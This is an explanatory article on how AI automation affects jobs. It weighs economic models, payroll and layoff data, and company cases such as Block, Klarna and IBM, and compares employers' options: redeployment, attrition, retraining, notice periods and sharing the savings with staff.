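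Owners also spend money. Albrecht argues that every dollar of output is somebody's income, and that owners' savings can pay for investments such as data centres. In the model, if owners spent half of their profits in the industry, the gap would narrow from 28 points to 23. What they spent elsewhere would help other industries. A slump is still possible, because output and income can fall together when people save and nobody wants to invest. Finviz, a stock-market website, reports one commentator's view that the Federal Reserve still has room to cut interest rates if that happens. Lower rates encourage investment, but they wouldn't restore displaced workers' old wages.

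In *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, Bayraktar (2026) models a whole economy in which wages, prices and savings all adjust. Automation can either raise or lower consumption in this model. In one scenario, automation replaces a great deal of less skilled work and makes it harder for people to move into skilled work, while few people at home receive the profits. Consumption is then lower than it would have been without automation. In another scenario, consumption rises because productivity grows faster, less work is exposed to automation and ownership is broader.

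The bad scenario rests on harsh assumptions. At the level of automation it produces, paid work for each less skilled person falls by about 80%, and equipment loses its value three times as fast. Bayraktar calls it a stress test, not a central estimate. Reversing one assumption, so that AI helps people move into skilled work, raises consumption substantially for the same amount of automation. American data on AI use, pay, investment and share ownership put the United States near the boundary between the two scenarios. These results bear on how much spending disappears, but Bayraktar doesn't examine whether companies would profit from joint restraint.

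No company data have yet confirmed or refuted the Layoff Trap. A cheaper technology normally raises profits, so evidence for the trap would be an industry in which companies automate, lay off many people and then see profits fall. Researchers would still have to rule out an ordinary recession, which also brings layoffs and lower profits. The effect should be strongest where many small companies compete. Customer support is a good place to look, since thousands of companies are replacing staff there at the same time. AI has so far displaced too few people for the effect to show, and Business Wire describes the finding as "a structural vulnerability rather than an active crisis".

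### Too much automation without any rivals

Daron Acemoglu of MIT and Pascual Restrepo, then at Boston University, had argued for years that companies automate too much, for reasons that would apply even to a monopolist. In *Automation and New Tasks*, they separate several effects of technology on work. Automation takes tasks away from people, but it also raises productivity, which increases demand for workers in other tasks. New technology also creates tasks that nobody did before. They estimate that between 1947 and 1987 automation reduced American demand for labour by 0.48% a year and new tasks raised it by 0.47%. Between 1987 and 2017 the loss grew to 0.70% a year, while the gain from new tasks fell to 0.35%. They infer both effects indirectly, from changes in the share of each industry's income that goes to workers.

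The damage is greatest with what Acemoglu and Restrepo call "so-so" automation, which is only slightly cheaper or better than the people it replaces. It displaces as many workers as a much better machine would, but it saves too little to create much work elsewhere. Popular Science's *Workplace automation could affect income inequality even more than we thought* describes it as helping companies far more than workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo blame automation since the 1980s for greater inequality, stagnant wages and weaker productivity, according to Axios' *The problem with automation* (2019).

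Companies buy so-so technology because they compare its cost with the wage they pay. The right comparison for society is with what the worker could produce elsewhere, which may be much less than the wage. This gap can arise because some employers pay above the going rate to keep good staff, or because some workers have skills that are worth little in another job. Tax rules that favour equipment over labour can further encourage companies to buy such technology.

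The example of the five companies shows how this differs from the Layoff Trap. Suppose the 30% of the old wage that displaced workers recover comes entirely from new jobs. Replacing a worker saves the company 0.7 of the old wage, but the economy spends 0.3 on AI to free a person whose work elsewhere is worth 0.3. The economy gains nothing from the replacement and loses the money spent on integrating the AI. A monopolist would still automate 35% of its positions.

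To correct this, a tax would have to equal the difference between a displaced worker's old and new wages, which is 0.7 per position instead of 0.28. A monopolist would owe it too. In this example the tax would stop automation altogether, but no tax would be due if displaced workers went straight into equally good jobs. An employer can't tell how much spending its layoffs will cost the rest of its industry, but it can make a fair guess at what its own staff would earn if they had to leave.

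## Must a company cut jobs because its rivals do?

Rivals put some companies under pressure to cut jobs, but several of the best-known cuts of 2026 came from companies whose profits were growing. The pressure depends partly on what work AI can already do in place of people. By late 2026, AI seems to have reduced hiring of young Americans for some kinds of office work without putting large numbers of people out of work.

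### What has AI done to jobs so far?

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, a payroll company whose records cover millions of American workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses these records to compare occupations highly exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, with less exposed ones. By June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the exposed occupations was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment among their peers in less exposed ones. In a November 2025 version of the paper, the relative decline was 16%.

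Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and the study finds no widespread job losses. Companies are mostly hiring fewer young people, not dismissing the ones they have. The decline is concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them. Employment is flat or rising in occupations where AI mainly helps people do their own work.

The gap remains when the researchers exclude technology companies or account for remote work and higher interest rates. But it shrinks when they account for education, part of it predates generative AI, and it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. The researchers present the gap as an early warning and don't claim to have proved that AI caused it.

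Unemployment figures show no such damage. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found that recent graduates' unemployment did not jump in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers, and did not rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or of young people without degrees. The findings were the same when they included people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. Both studies can be right, because a graduate who works in a hotel when nobody is hiring junior programmers is missing from an exposed occupation but isn't unemployed.

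White-collar work as a whole has also been weak. The United States has 1.5 million (about 4.5%) fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued at its pre-pandemic rate, according to research described by Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*. The researchers warn that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring spree may explain part of the shortfall. In a Census Bureau survey last winter, 95.7% of companies said AI had not changed their total employment over six months, while 2.3% reported an increase and 2.0% a decrease, according to Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*. Large and small firms gave similar answers. AI models have improved a good deal since the survey, however.

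If AI is having a large effect on jobs, it should appear early in call centres. Worldwide, they employ 5.3% fewer people than at their peak in December 2023, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026). Of 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the last eight were lower than a year earlier. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment used to rise and fall with other office work. Since the release of ChatGPT, it has stalled or declined while other office work has kept growing, so a general slowdown is an unlikely explanation.

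Still, a 5% fall in almost three years is slow for work that AI supposedly does well. Fortune (2026) reports that AI may even help some offshore call centres, because translation tools let companies hire people who don't speak their customers' language. *where will call center workers go*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says a call costs $2–10 when a person answers it and pennies when AI does. It attributes the slow change to technology that isn't yet good enough and to customers who prefer people.

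### AI as a reason and as an excuse

American employers blamed AI for 142,393 of the job cuts they announced between January and November 2026, according to 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). That was 21% of all announced cuts and 160% more than in the same months of 2025. The figures come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, and they count announced cuts, some of them planned for years ahead. Procter & Gamble, for example, plans to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20–30% by 2030.

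Yet employers announced 41% fewer job cuts in total than in the same months of 2025 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). Much of that fall came from government, which had made huge cuts the year before, but the total without government still fell by nearly a quarter. If AI were adding many layoffs to those that would have happened without it, the total would probably not have fallen so far. Some employers may have started citing AI as the reason for cuts they would have made anyway.

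Chief executives have a motive to blame AI for job cuts, because it sounds more forward-looking than admitting to weak sales or careless hiring. Since March 2025, New York State has asked companies that file notices of mass layoffs whether automation was a reason. Bloomberg reported in early 2026 that, in almost a year, none of about 160 companies had said it was. Companies may also have had reasons to avoid that answer, but the result suggests that some tell investors one thing and officials another. *AI Transformation Requires Redesigning Work, Not Cutting Roles*, an article in Harvard Business Review, warns against this "AI-washing", which can damage a company's culture without changing how it works.

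Other companies cut jobs to pay for AI rather than to have AI do the work. According to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Oracle laid off 21,000 people to move resources into AI, and Cisco plans to cut 4,000 jobs to focus on AI. Such a company would have to find the money somewhere even if its own AI tools replaced nobody.

The counts can also miss cuts in which AI played a part. When the payments company Block gave more staff notice of layoffs in November 2026, it mentioned "better tools to handle routine tasks" but not AI. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how many cuts are wrongly blamed on AI. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports a sensible test from Challenger and the data company Lightcast: a plan to cut jobs because of AI should name the work that AI changes.

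### Block, Klarna and companies that chose differently

On 26 February 2026 Jack Dorsey, chief executive of Block, which owns the payment services Cash App and Square, announced that the company would shrink from more than 10,000 employees to fewer than 6,000. "We’re not making this decision because we’re in trouble," he wrote, arguing that AI tools allowed smaller teams to do more, according to Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again* (2026).

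AI was probably only part of the reason. Block had about 3,800 employees at the end of 2019 and 13,000 by late 2023, when Dorsey admitted that its workforce had grown much faster than its business. It had already cut about 1,000 jobs in January 2024 and 931 in March 2025.

Block has done well since. In the third quarter of 2026, its gross profit rose 22% from a year earlier, and its adjusted operating income, which excludes items such as restructuring costs, rose from $480 million to $923 million. Block also raised its full-year profit forecast (Shaju and Srivastava, 2026, *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth*). Its shares rose 15.3% the next day, though SmartArena's *Block* (2026) cautions that no single event reliably explains the move. Spending on product development fell 11% (商傳媒, 2026, *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市*). Dorsey says that Block now ships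 products faster and that other businesses could copy its approach (Adams, 2026, *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*).

Even if the layoffs had already produced their full saving, they would explain only about half of the $443 million rise in Block's adjusted operating income. Block expects them to save $800–900 million a year, or at most $225 million a quarter. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) attributes almost the whole rise to rapid growth in Cash App's lending. Rivals did not force Block to cut jobs, because if it had kept everyone and its lending had grown just as fast, its profit on this measure would still have been more than 45% higher than a year before.

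Lending also brings risks unrelated to staffing. Block's losses on loans and other money owed to it rose by 65.6%, to $601.7 million. Dorsey had defended one large cut in February by saying that repeated rounds destroy morale and trust. But the company began another round on 4 November, the day after it reported these results.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the usual example of an employer that replaced people with AI and regretted it. In 2024 it said its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that focusing too much on cost had lowered the quality of service, and that Klarna was recruiting people again so customers could always reach a human.

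The reversal was smaller than it sounded, because Klarna kept most of the automation and restored some human help where customers had missed it. Its workforce, which had shrunk mostly because Klarna did not replace people who left, kept shrinking after the announcement. It fell from about 5,500 in 2022 to about 2,900 by autumn 2025, when Klarna estimated that the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents. Revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was 26% higher than a year earlier, but Klarna made a net loss of $95 million, partly because it had to set money aside for possible losses on new loans. Neither figure is much evidence about its decision on customer service.

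Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed itself more completely. In July 2025 it said an AI voice system had made 45 customer-service jobs unnecessary. The staff's union said calls were rising and managers had to help answer them. In August the bank apologised and let the 45 people stay. That month it also reported a record annual profit of A$10.25 billion, so it could easily afford their wages.

In February 2026, the month of Block's big cut, IBM announced that it would triple its entry-level hiring in the United States, including for jobs that many people expected AI to take. IBM was already willing to automate, and had replaced a couple of hundred human-resources staff with AI. It redesigned the new junior jobs so that, for example, young developers would spend less time on routine coding and more time with customers.

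These companies could buy much the same AI models, but their businesses differ too much for a fair comparison of their results. Employers can choose how to use the tools. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) describes a randomised trial at Procter & Gamble in which one employee with AI did as well at developing product ideas as a whole team without it. A manager could respond by employing fewer people or by developing more products.

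### What would it cost to hold back?

In *Companies Don't Have to Slash Jobs Because of AI*, an essay in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, Andrew Winston says he thinks executives exaggerate the cost of restraint. He once told the chief operating officer of a large corporation how environmental spending can create value over time. The officer agreed that there were reasons for it but said, "we can't go under," although his company had made a $10 billion profit the year before.

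Winston answers by supposing that the company had promised investors 4% growth, which would bring its profit to $10.4 billion. Spending $100 million on cutting carbon emissions or improving its materials would have lowered that profit to $10.3 billion. The company would still have grown by 3%, and might have been better prepared for a jump in the price of oil. Winston thinks companies can likewise afford to keep more of their people than they claim, and that those that keep developing talent may have an advantage later.

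Winston's example is about climate spending and doesn't carry over neatly to jobs. At $100,000 a person, $100 million would pay 1,000 people for one year. The company would have to spend it again the next year, and the saving it gave up would grow as AI improved. The sums can also be much larger relative to profit. Block expects to save $800–900 million a year, which is between a fifth and a quarter of its adjusted operating income at the third-quarter rate, whereas Winston's $100 million is about 1% of profit. Block could have given up the saving and stayed very profitable, but its shareholders would have noticed the difference.

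Companies with thin margins have less room to keep jobs that AI could replace. The table shows three companies that could each use AI to cut their payroll by a tenth but decide not to. Apart from Winston's profit figure, the numbers are invented.

| | Payroll | Profit with the cut | Saving given up | Share of profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Winston's company** | $10bn | $10.4bn | $1bn | 10% |
| **Supermarket chain** | $1bn | $200m | $100m | 50% |
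| **Call-centre operator** | $650m | $80m | $65m | 81% |

None of the three would go out of business, though the call-centre operator would be left with $15 million and could lose money in a bad year.

A much cheaper rival threatens a company more than a thin margin does. The chief executive of TaskUs, which runs customer support for other companies, has said that AI agents could cut its cost by 25–50%, Revelio Labs reports. Suppose an operator charges its clients $1 billion a year and spends $920 million on the work, which leaves an 8% margin. A rival that does the same work for 25% less spends $690 million, so it can charge $750 million and earn the same margin. If the first operator matched that price without changing how it works, it would lose $170 million a year, and if it kept its old price, most clients would eventually leave.

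Such an operator can't carry on as before. It might still keep its people if AI helped each of them handle a third more calls, because it would then earn its old revenue at the new price. But it would have to find a third more calls, and not every operator can do that at once. Tawil lists competition from "AI-first businesses" among the reasons some experts expect layoffs to speed up. Companies that sell a standard service to clients who care mainly about price are most exposed to that competition. A bank that runs its own call centre is under less pressure, since few customers choose a bank by how much it spends on answering calls.

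The earlier Layoff Trap model supports the same conclusion, since a company that automates slightly less than the most profitable amount gives up very little profit. Winston accepts that restraint would make some companies less competitive, and that the harm from displacement, unlike climate damage, may never reach the companies that cause it. He calls his proposal "a hard sell" and thinks that making restraint last may take government policy as well as persuasion.

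### Do layoffs pay?

All these sums depend on a company getting the expected saving when it cuts jobs. Past layoffs have often had disappointing results. A 1997 study by Wayne Cascio, Clifford Young and James Morris followed companies in the S&P 500 index between 1980 and 1994. Companies that only cut staff did not earn significantly higher returns than their industry average, while those that also restructured their assets, for instance by selling factories, did better.

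In the Taipei Times in late 2025, Gautam Mukunda of the Yale School of Management summarised research on companies that cut jobs in good times, as Block did. The companies studied later performed worse financially than competitors that kept their staff, and the damage was greatest in innovative, fast-growing industries. A study of more than 2,000 Spanish companies found that innovation fell when layoffs coincided with big changes in equipment or working methods, because frightened employees took fewer risks. Adopting AI usually involves such changes. In Britain, large layoffs held back innovation, but small and medium-sized ones did not hold it back significantly. Mukunda concedes that cuts can help a company with too many idle resources, and Block may well have been such a company after years of rapid hiring.

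More recent evidence is thinner. A Gartner survey cited by Harvard Business Review found that 80% of companies reduced their workforce when they introduced autonomous AI systems, but that these cuts were not associated with a higher return on the investment. This counts against the idea that companies profit from AI mainly by cutting jobs, though it doesn't show that the cuts did harm.

Layoffs can also lead other employees to quit. Charlie Trevor and Anthony Nyberg found in 2008 that companies that laid off 1% of their staff later had about 31% more voluntary resignations than would otherwise be expected. Those who quit are often the people who can most easily find another job. *The AI efficiency illusion* (Roy, 2025) reports that 74% of employees who survive layoffs say they have become less productive, and that 77% see more mistakes. The same percentages appear in a 2008 survey by Leadership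 IQ, a training firm. They are weak evidence of how much output fell, because they are old and record what upset people said about their workplace.

Most of this research can't separate cause from correlation. Companies often cut jobs because managers see trouble coming, so their profits might have fallen anyway. Good employees may resign because they see the same trouble. Comparing only companies that were prospering reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since managers know things about their business that accounts don't show. The same caution applies to companies whose profits rise after layoffs.

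An experiment avoids this difficulty. Matthias Heinz and colleagues set up a real call centre and hired people to work two shifts. Between the shifts, they laid off part of the workforce in some groups and not in others. In the groups with layoffs, the people who kept their jobs became 12% less productive. Business conditions can't explain the difference, because the researchers decided where the layoffs would happen. The staff also had no career at the call centre to protect, so they seem to have been reacting to how it treated their colleagues. A temporary job is very different from a career, and the effect could fade or grow over time. But if staff at an ordinary company reacted as strongly, laying off 10% of them would reduce the output of those who stayed by more than the departing workers had produced, unless AI made up for it.

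Investors don't reliably reward layoffs. Winston writes that they "often love companies that fire people", and Block's shares rose by more than 15% after its February announcement, though Block published its results at the same time. Henry Farber and Kevin Hallock studied layoff announcements by large American companies between 1970 and 1999, and found that share prices typically fell a little after an announcement in the 1970s, but that the average change was close to zero by the 1990s. Investors may take a layoff as a sign that costs will fall or that sales are worse than they thought, so prices may move either way. A rise on the day shows only what investors expect the layoff to do.

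### Who will train the next senior staff?

Winston's business case for restraint rests mainly on junior jobs. Law firms, consultancies and banks have long hired many young people, trained and tested them, and promoted a few to senior roles. A company that stops hiring at the bottom saves money at once but runs short of experienced people years later. Irwin and Brown report that in the year to June 2026, the share of job advertisements aimed at beginners was 3–8% below its recent average in industries that use AI widely, but barely changed across the broader economy.

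A company can foresee a shortage of trained staff and still leave the training to others, because the people it trains can take their skills to a rival. AI makes this more tempting. The routine work that junior staff did used to cover much of the cost of training them, and AI now does a lot of that work cheaply.

Suppose a junior costs a firm €60,000 a year in pay and supervision and does routine work worth €50,000, so three years of training cost the firm €30,000. If AI can do the same work for €5,000 a year, the junior's work is worth only €5,000 a year to the firm, and the training costs €165,000. Suppose also that a fully trained person later earns whichever firm employs them €200,000 more than they cost, and that half of all trainees leave for competitors. The firm that trains a junior can then expect to get back €100,000. It gained €70,000 from the training before AI but loses €65,000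 with AI, even though the industry as a whole would still gain €35,000. The value that departing trainees take to competitors is an externality, and if every firm ignores it, the industry trains too few people.

Shortages should eventually correct some of this. If nobody trains juniors, experienced people become scarce and expensive, so a firm gains more from having trained its own. But a firm that notices the shortage in 2031 can't produce someone with five years' experience by 2032. IBM's head of human resources gave a similar reason for hiring more beginners. She argued that companies that stop doing so will later lack mid-level managers and have to hire them away from competitors at a higher price.

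Junior staff may also be useful sooner than that. Frank Nagle, a researcher at the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, warns that companies that lay off lower-level workers may miss out on AI's real benefits.

The case for training is weakest where it assumes that companies will still need experienced people. The ADP records show no comparable fall in experienced workers' employment so far, but AI is improving quickly, and a firm that expects AI to do senior work within five years has little reason to spend €165,000 on a trainee. If that forecast is wrong, the firm will have to hire people its competitors paid to train, and there may not be enough of them.

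## What can an employer do for its staff, and what works?

A company that adopts AI and wants to treat its staff well has to decide what to do with the time AI saves. It can find better work for people to do, let the team shrink gradually, or give some of the gain to the staff. Some of these choices pay for themselves, but others cost money every year, which matters if a cheaper rival appears.

### Tools that help people do their jobs

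The best-known evidence for augmentation comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 support agents at a large company that sells business software. During customer chats, an assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, suggested replies that agents could edit or ignore. The company gave agents access at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had the assistant with those still waiting for it.

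Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that access to an AI assistant raised the number of problems customer service agents solved per hour by 15% on average, and by 30% among less skilled and less experienced agents. With the assistant, agents two months into the job did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't have it. Agents who had used the assistant still did better than before when it broke down, so some of the gain came from learning. Customers were also more polite, and fewer new agents quit. The most skilled agents gained little speed, and the quality of their chats fell slightly.

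Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, ran a stricter test in early 2024 by randomly choosing which agents got a similar tool. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports four weeks of results for 5,940 agents with less than a year's service. Agents with access identified the customer's problem 7.9% faster, but whole chats were only 1.1% shorter. Customers gave slightly better ratings but were just as likely to come back within three days with the same problem.

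Among the best fifth of Alibaba's agents, ratings fell and more customers had to return. These agents handle several chats at once, and when they used the tool they spent longer away from each one. This happened even though the tool was optional. Ni and colleagues suggest showing top performers their results so they can see when the tool is hurting their work.

Two other experiments suggest that some users gain more from AI than others. Gálvez and Lombardi (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, gave 1,174 adults a business problem to solve, some with AI and some without. Everyone did better with AI, and less educated people gained most. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, asked people to teach themselves a technical subject. Their gains depended on how well they could question the AI and check its answers, a skill their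 grades didn't predict. Those who were bad at this gained little or did worse, but giving people a map of the subject's main concepts narrowed the gap. An employer that buys everyone a licence but offers no guidance will probably waste part of the money.

None of this guarantees anyone a job. If the number of customers stays the same, 87 agents who are each 15% more productive can do the work of 100. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Elevate Before You Eliminate*, therefore argue that a company should try to redesign a job before it cuts it. They propose five steps:

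1. List the tasks in the job and who makes which decisions.
2. Measure how much routine time AI frees.
3. Measure how much of that time people now spend on judgement, unusual cases and coordination.
4. Count the time they spend checking the AI's work.
5. Check quality, serious errors, beginners' progress and moves within the company before deciding that anyone is redundant.

In customer support, for instance, AI might draft routine answers while people handle angry customers and find out why the same complaint keeps coming up. The paper is a proposal, and nobody has tested the whole method. According to the paper, some jobs will also run out of useful new work, and those that consist of answering simple questions will do so early. The measuring is still worthwhile, because without it a manager can't know whether there is time to spare.

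### Shrinking without dismissals

If a team needs fewer people, the company can stop replacing those who leave. Klarna shrank its workforce mostly this way. About 2% of American employees quit each month in 2025, so an average employer that stopped hiring would lose about a fifth of its staff within a year. But office workers quit less often than waiters, and people tend to quit less when other jobs are scarce.

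A company that relies on attrition can't choose who leaves, and may lose the only people who understand its billing system. Attrition also protects current staff but leaves fewer openings for applicants. Employment of young Americans in jobs exposed to AI has fallen mostly because companies are hiring fewer of them, so an employer that has never dismissed anyone may still be contributing to the decline.

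Moving people to other work inside the company avoids some of these problems. Reuters reported in 2023 that Ingka, which runs most IKEA stores, had trained 8,500 call-centre workers as interior design advisers since 2021, while a chatbot handled 47% of enquiries to its call centres. Sales through remote design advice reached €1.3 billion in the 2022 financial year. Some of those customers would have bought the furniture anyway, so the figure overstates what the advisers added. Still, Ingka had found work for its staff that customers would pay for, and a company without such work can't do the same.

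### Retraining for a real vacancy

Some forms of training work much better than others. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) reviews four randomised evaluations, with 6,465 participants, of programmes that train people for industries where local employers are hiring. The organisers screen applicants, teach them job-specific and general work skills, and help them find a job. Participants earned 14–38% more than the control groups in the year after training. In the three evaluations with longer follow-ups, of between five and eleven years, they still earned 12–34% more in the latest year measured. They earned more mainly because they got better-paid jobs.

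One of the programmes, in Milwaukee, belonged to an association of employers and unions. It ran courses of two to eight weeks in response to specific requests from employers, which is close to what an employer does when it trains its own staff for a post it has to fill. The Milwaukee programme was one of three established programmes that each raised earnings by 27–35% in the second year.

General public training has a weaker record. *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (U.S. Department of Labor, 2018) reports on a national randomised trial of people who used American government job centres. It found inconclusive evidence that training brought no gain within 30 months. The National Skills Coalition points out that the trial was a poor test, because half of the people with access to the training never took any and many in the comparison group found courses elsewhere. Of those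 with access, 27% completed a vocational credential, against 22% of the comparison group. Even if a credential raised someone's pay by 20%, a difference of five percentage points would raise the group's average pay by only about 1%.

In *Does Federally Funded Job Training Work?*, Andersson, Holzer and colleagues studied the same federal scheme in two states, without a randomised trial. They found moderate benefits for disadvantaged adults but none for people who had lost established jobs, which is another reason for doubt. The successful industry programmes also mostly served low-paid, carefully screened applicants. A 50-year-old accountant may benefit less than they did from starting again, and may have more to lose.

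More recent results are better for workers exposed to AI. *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) compares people who took publicly funded training with similar people who got only help with their job search. For those from highly exposed occupations, the earnings gain from training rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024. Most of the gain came from moving into less exposed work, and a smaller part from learning to work with AI. People who choose to train may be more determined, so some of the gain may not come from the training. Still, if an employer has an opening for someone to manage client accounts, training a copywriter for that job may help more than training them to write prompts.

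### When people do have to go

Losing a job lowers a person's earnings for years, though how many years depends on how many others lose theirs. *Reconsidering the Cost of Job Loss* (Cederlöf, 2025) uses a Swedish rule that the last person hired must usually be the first to go. It estimates the cost of a layoff by comparing the later earnings of people hired just after the cut-off, who lost their jobs, with those of similar colleagues hired just before it, who kept theirs. One to two years after notice, those who lost their jobs earned about 40% less. On average they had caught up after seven years.

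Permanent losses appeared only in large layoffs. Using the usual method for studying mass layoffs, Cederlöf found that workers still earned 14–21% less after ten years. They stayed unemployed longer, and more of them gave up looking for work. This suggests that a company does less harm by dismissing 20 people at a time than 200 at once. The benefit may disappear if every employer in a city cuts the same kind of job in the same year, because the people dismissed will compete for the same few vacancies. Repeated rounds of layoffs can also damage morale, as Jack Dorsey argued.

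Employers can give departing staff time, money or help. Time seems to improve their next job more than money does. Cederlöf, Fredriksson and colleagues (2024), in *Mandatory notice and layoff, job search, and efficiency*, used Swedish agreements that give longer notice to workers over 55. An extra month of notice raised wages in the next job by 1.7%. Severance pay had no effect on later wages and lengthened the time people spent without work. People search more effectively while they still have a job, perhaps because they can wait for a good offer.

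The drawback is that people work less once they know they are leaving. Their productivity fell by about a third. If an employee costs €50,000 a year, the employer loses about €1,400 of work during a month's notice, while a month's severance costs about €4,200. But if AI has already taken over the job, the employee may have nothing useful to do, and notice then costs as much as severance. The employer could then let people spend the month looking for work on full pay. Severance is still worth paying, because it covers rent and food for people who don't find a job in time.

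Good evidence supports personal help with the job search. In the same national trial that did not show a benefit from training, offering people one-to-one help from staff raised their earnings by about $7,100, or 20%, over 30 months (Fortson, Rotz and colleagues, 2017, *National Experimental Evaluation of Adult and Dislocated Worker Programs*). Government advisers gave that help, and a few online seminars from a firm the employer hires may achieve much less.

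### A team of 100 with a fifth of its time free

Suppose AI tools free 20% of a 100-person team's time and the amount of existing work stays the same. The company then needs only 80 people to do it. The figures below are invented and leave out the cost of the AI, which is the same in every case.

- Each person costs €50,000 a year.
- Ten people a year leave by choice, and replacing one costs €20,000. Before AI, the team therefore cost €5.2 million a year.
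- Anyone the company dismisses gets three months' paid notice and three months' severance. The shock makes five more colleagues leave in the first year, and the company replaces them.
- Anyone who moves to new work needs €10,000 of training and produces half as much in the first year as later.

The table gives the cost of the team after subtracting the value of any new work:

| | First year | Third year | Three years together |
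|---|---|---|---|
| **Dismiss 20 people at once** | €4.80m | €4.20m | €13.20m |
| **Don't replace the next 20 who leave** | €4.75m | €4.20m | €13.20m |
| **Move 20 people to work worth €60,000 a year each** | €4.80m | €4.00m | €12.80m |
| **Move 20 people to work worth €30,000 a year each** | €5.10m | €4.60m | €14.30m |

Dismissal saves wages sooner, but the employer must pay for notice and severance and then hire replacements for people who leave anyway. Waiting avoids both expenses. Under these assumptions, the two choices cost the same over three years. If only five people left each year, waiting would cost almost €1 million more than dismissal. If the employer owed just two weeks' notice and no severance, waiting would cost about €460,000 more.

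However, dismissal could make the remaining 80 employees less productive. A 12% fall, like the one in Heinz and colleagues' call-centre experiment, would cost €480,000 a year. That would make dismissal more expensive than waiting, even for the employer that owes only two weeks' notice.

Redeployment pays if the new work is worth at least €52,000 a year per person. Below that, the company pays people more than they bring in. Employers are tempted to overestimate the value of the new work when they want to avoid layoffs and to underestimate it when they don't.

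The company's accounts also leave out what the 20 people lose. If €40,000 of each person's cost is pay, and they lose 40% of it, as the Swedish workers did at first, their combined loss is €320,000 a year. Apart from any severance it pays, their employer bears none of this.

A saving of 20% is high by the standards of early studies. Users of AI chatbots in eleven Danish occupations reported saving about 2.8% of their working hours in 2024, according to *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025). Tools have improved a great deal since, but at 2.8% the team would have fewer than three people too many, and ordinary departures would remove that excess in about four months. Even a 20% saving would be spread across the team, giving each of the hundred people an hour and a half free every day rather than leaving 20 with nothing to do. A company that dismisses 20 people before reorganising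 the work may find that nobody is covering their tasks.

### Keeping a way in for beginners

IBM is the most prominent company to have redesigned its junior jobs instead of dropping them. Fortune reports that its junior human-resources staff now step in when a chatbot can't deal with a question. IBM's *The bottom rung returns as AI reshapes entry-level jobs* says that recruits also check AI's output for quality and bias, and that the company is hiring beginners in consulting, infrastructure and marketing as well as software.

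In June 2026 IBM repeated its plan to triple entry-level hiring, according to Fortune. But it declined to give a number, according to PYMNTS's *IBM to Triple Entry-Level Hiring as AI Rewrites Junior Roles*, so outsiders can't tell whether it is hiring thousands or recovering from a very low year. IBM also sells AI tools for human-resources departments, so it has an interest in showing that AI and hiring go together. It cites a survey in which 67% of chief executives said AI was increasing their entry-level headcount. The ADP payroll records, which are better evidence than chief executives' impressions, show the opposite for young people in jobs exposed to AI.

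In the earlier example, a firm that trains juniors lost €65,000 on each one once AI could do their routine work. But if redesigning the job raised the value of a junior's work from €5,000 to €27,000 a year, the firm would just about break even, even with half of its trainees still leaving for competitors.

Employers that use AI can find it hard to keep the tasks that teach people something. Matt Beane of the University of California, Santa Barbara, who founded a company that advises on this, scores each task by how much AI speeds it up and how much a person learns from doing it. A firm can then automate the tasks that teach nothing and leave some of the instructive ones to beginners, even where AI is faster. Beane also recommends small groups of apprentices under a senior coach, who sets them a very hard problem and then questions them about how they used AI to work on it. The firm has to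 pay for the coach's time, and no trial has yet compared people trained this way with people trained the old way.

### Who gets the savings?

A company can share the gains from AI through pay. *Workforce economics reshapes AI strategy* (Knight, 2026) describes IBM's own interview series, in which the company's head of human resources said it rewards staff for learning new skills as well as for results. IBM's finance chief put its productivity gains at $4.5 billion over three years and said they gave it room to invest in growth and people. Paying for skills gives staff a reason to learn AI tools, but it does little for those who are about to lose their jobs.

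Profit shares and company shares reach everyone who stays. If the team of 100 shrank to 80 through departures and the company shared a quarter of the €1 million annual saving, each person would get about €3,100 a year. The cost falls when profits fall, so this is easier to sustain than a permanent pay rise. The effect on performance is probably positive but small. A 2016 meta-analysis by Ernest O'Boyle and colleagues combined 102 samples of companies and found a correlation of only 0.04 between employee ownership and performance.

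Sharing revenue could also make staff more willing to help with AI. Bughin (2023), in *Does artificial intelligence kill employment growth*, builds a model in which companies share revenue with workers to win their cooperation in developing new products. In a 2017 survey of 3,000 large companies, jobs grew more where companies used AI for new products, which supports part of the model. The survey offers little evidence on whether revenue sharing caused the extra growth, and it predates generative AI.

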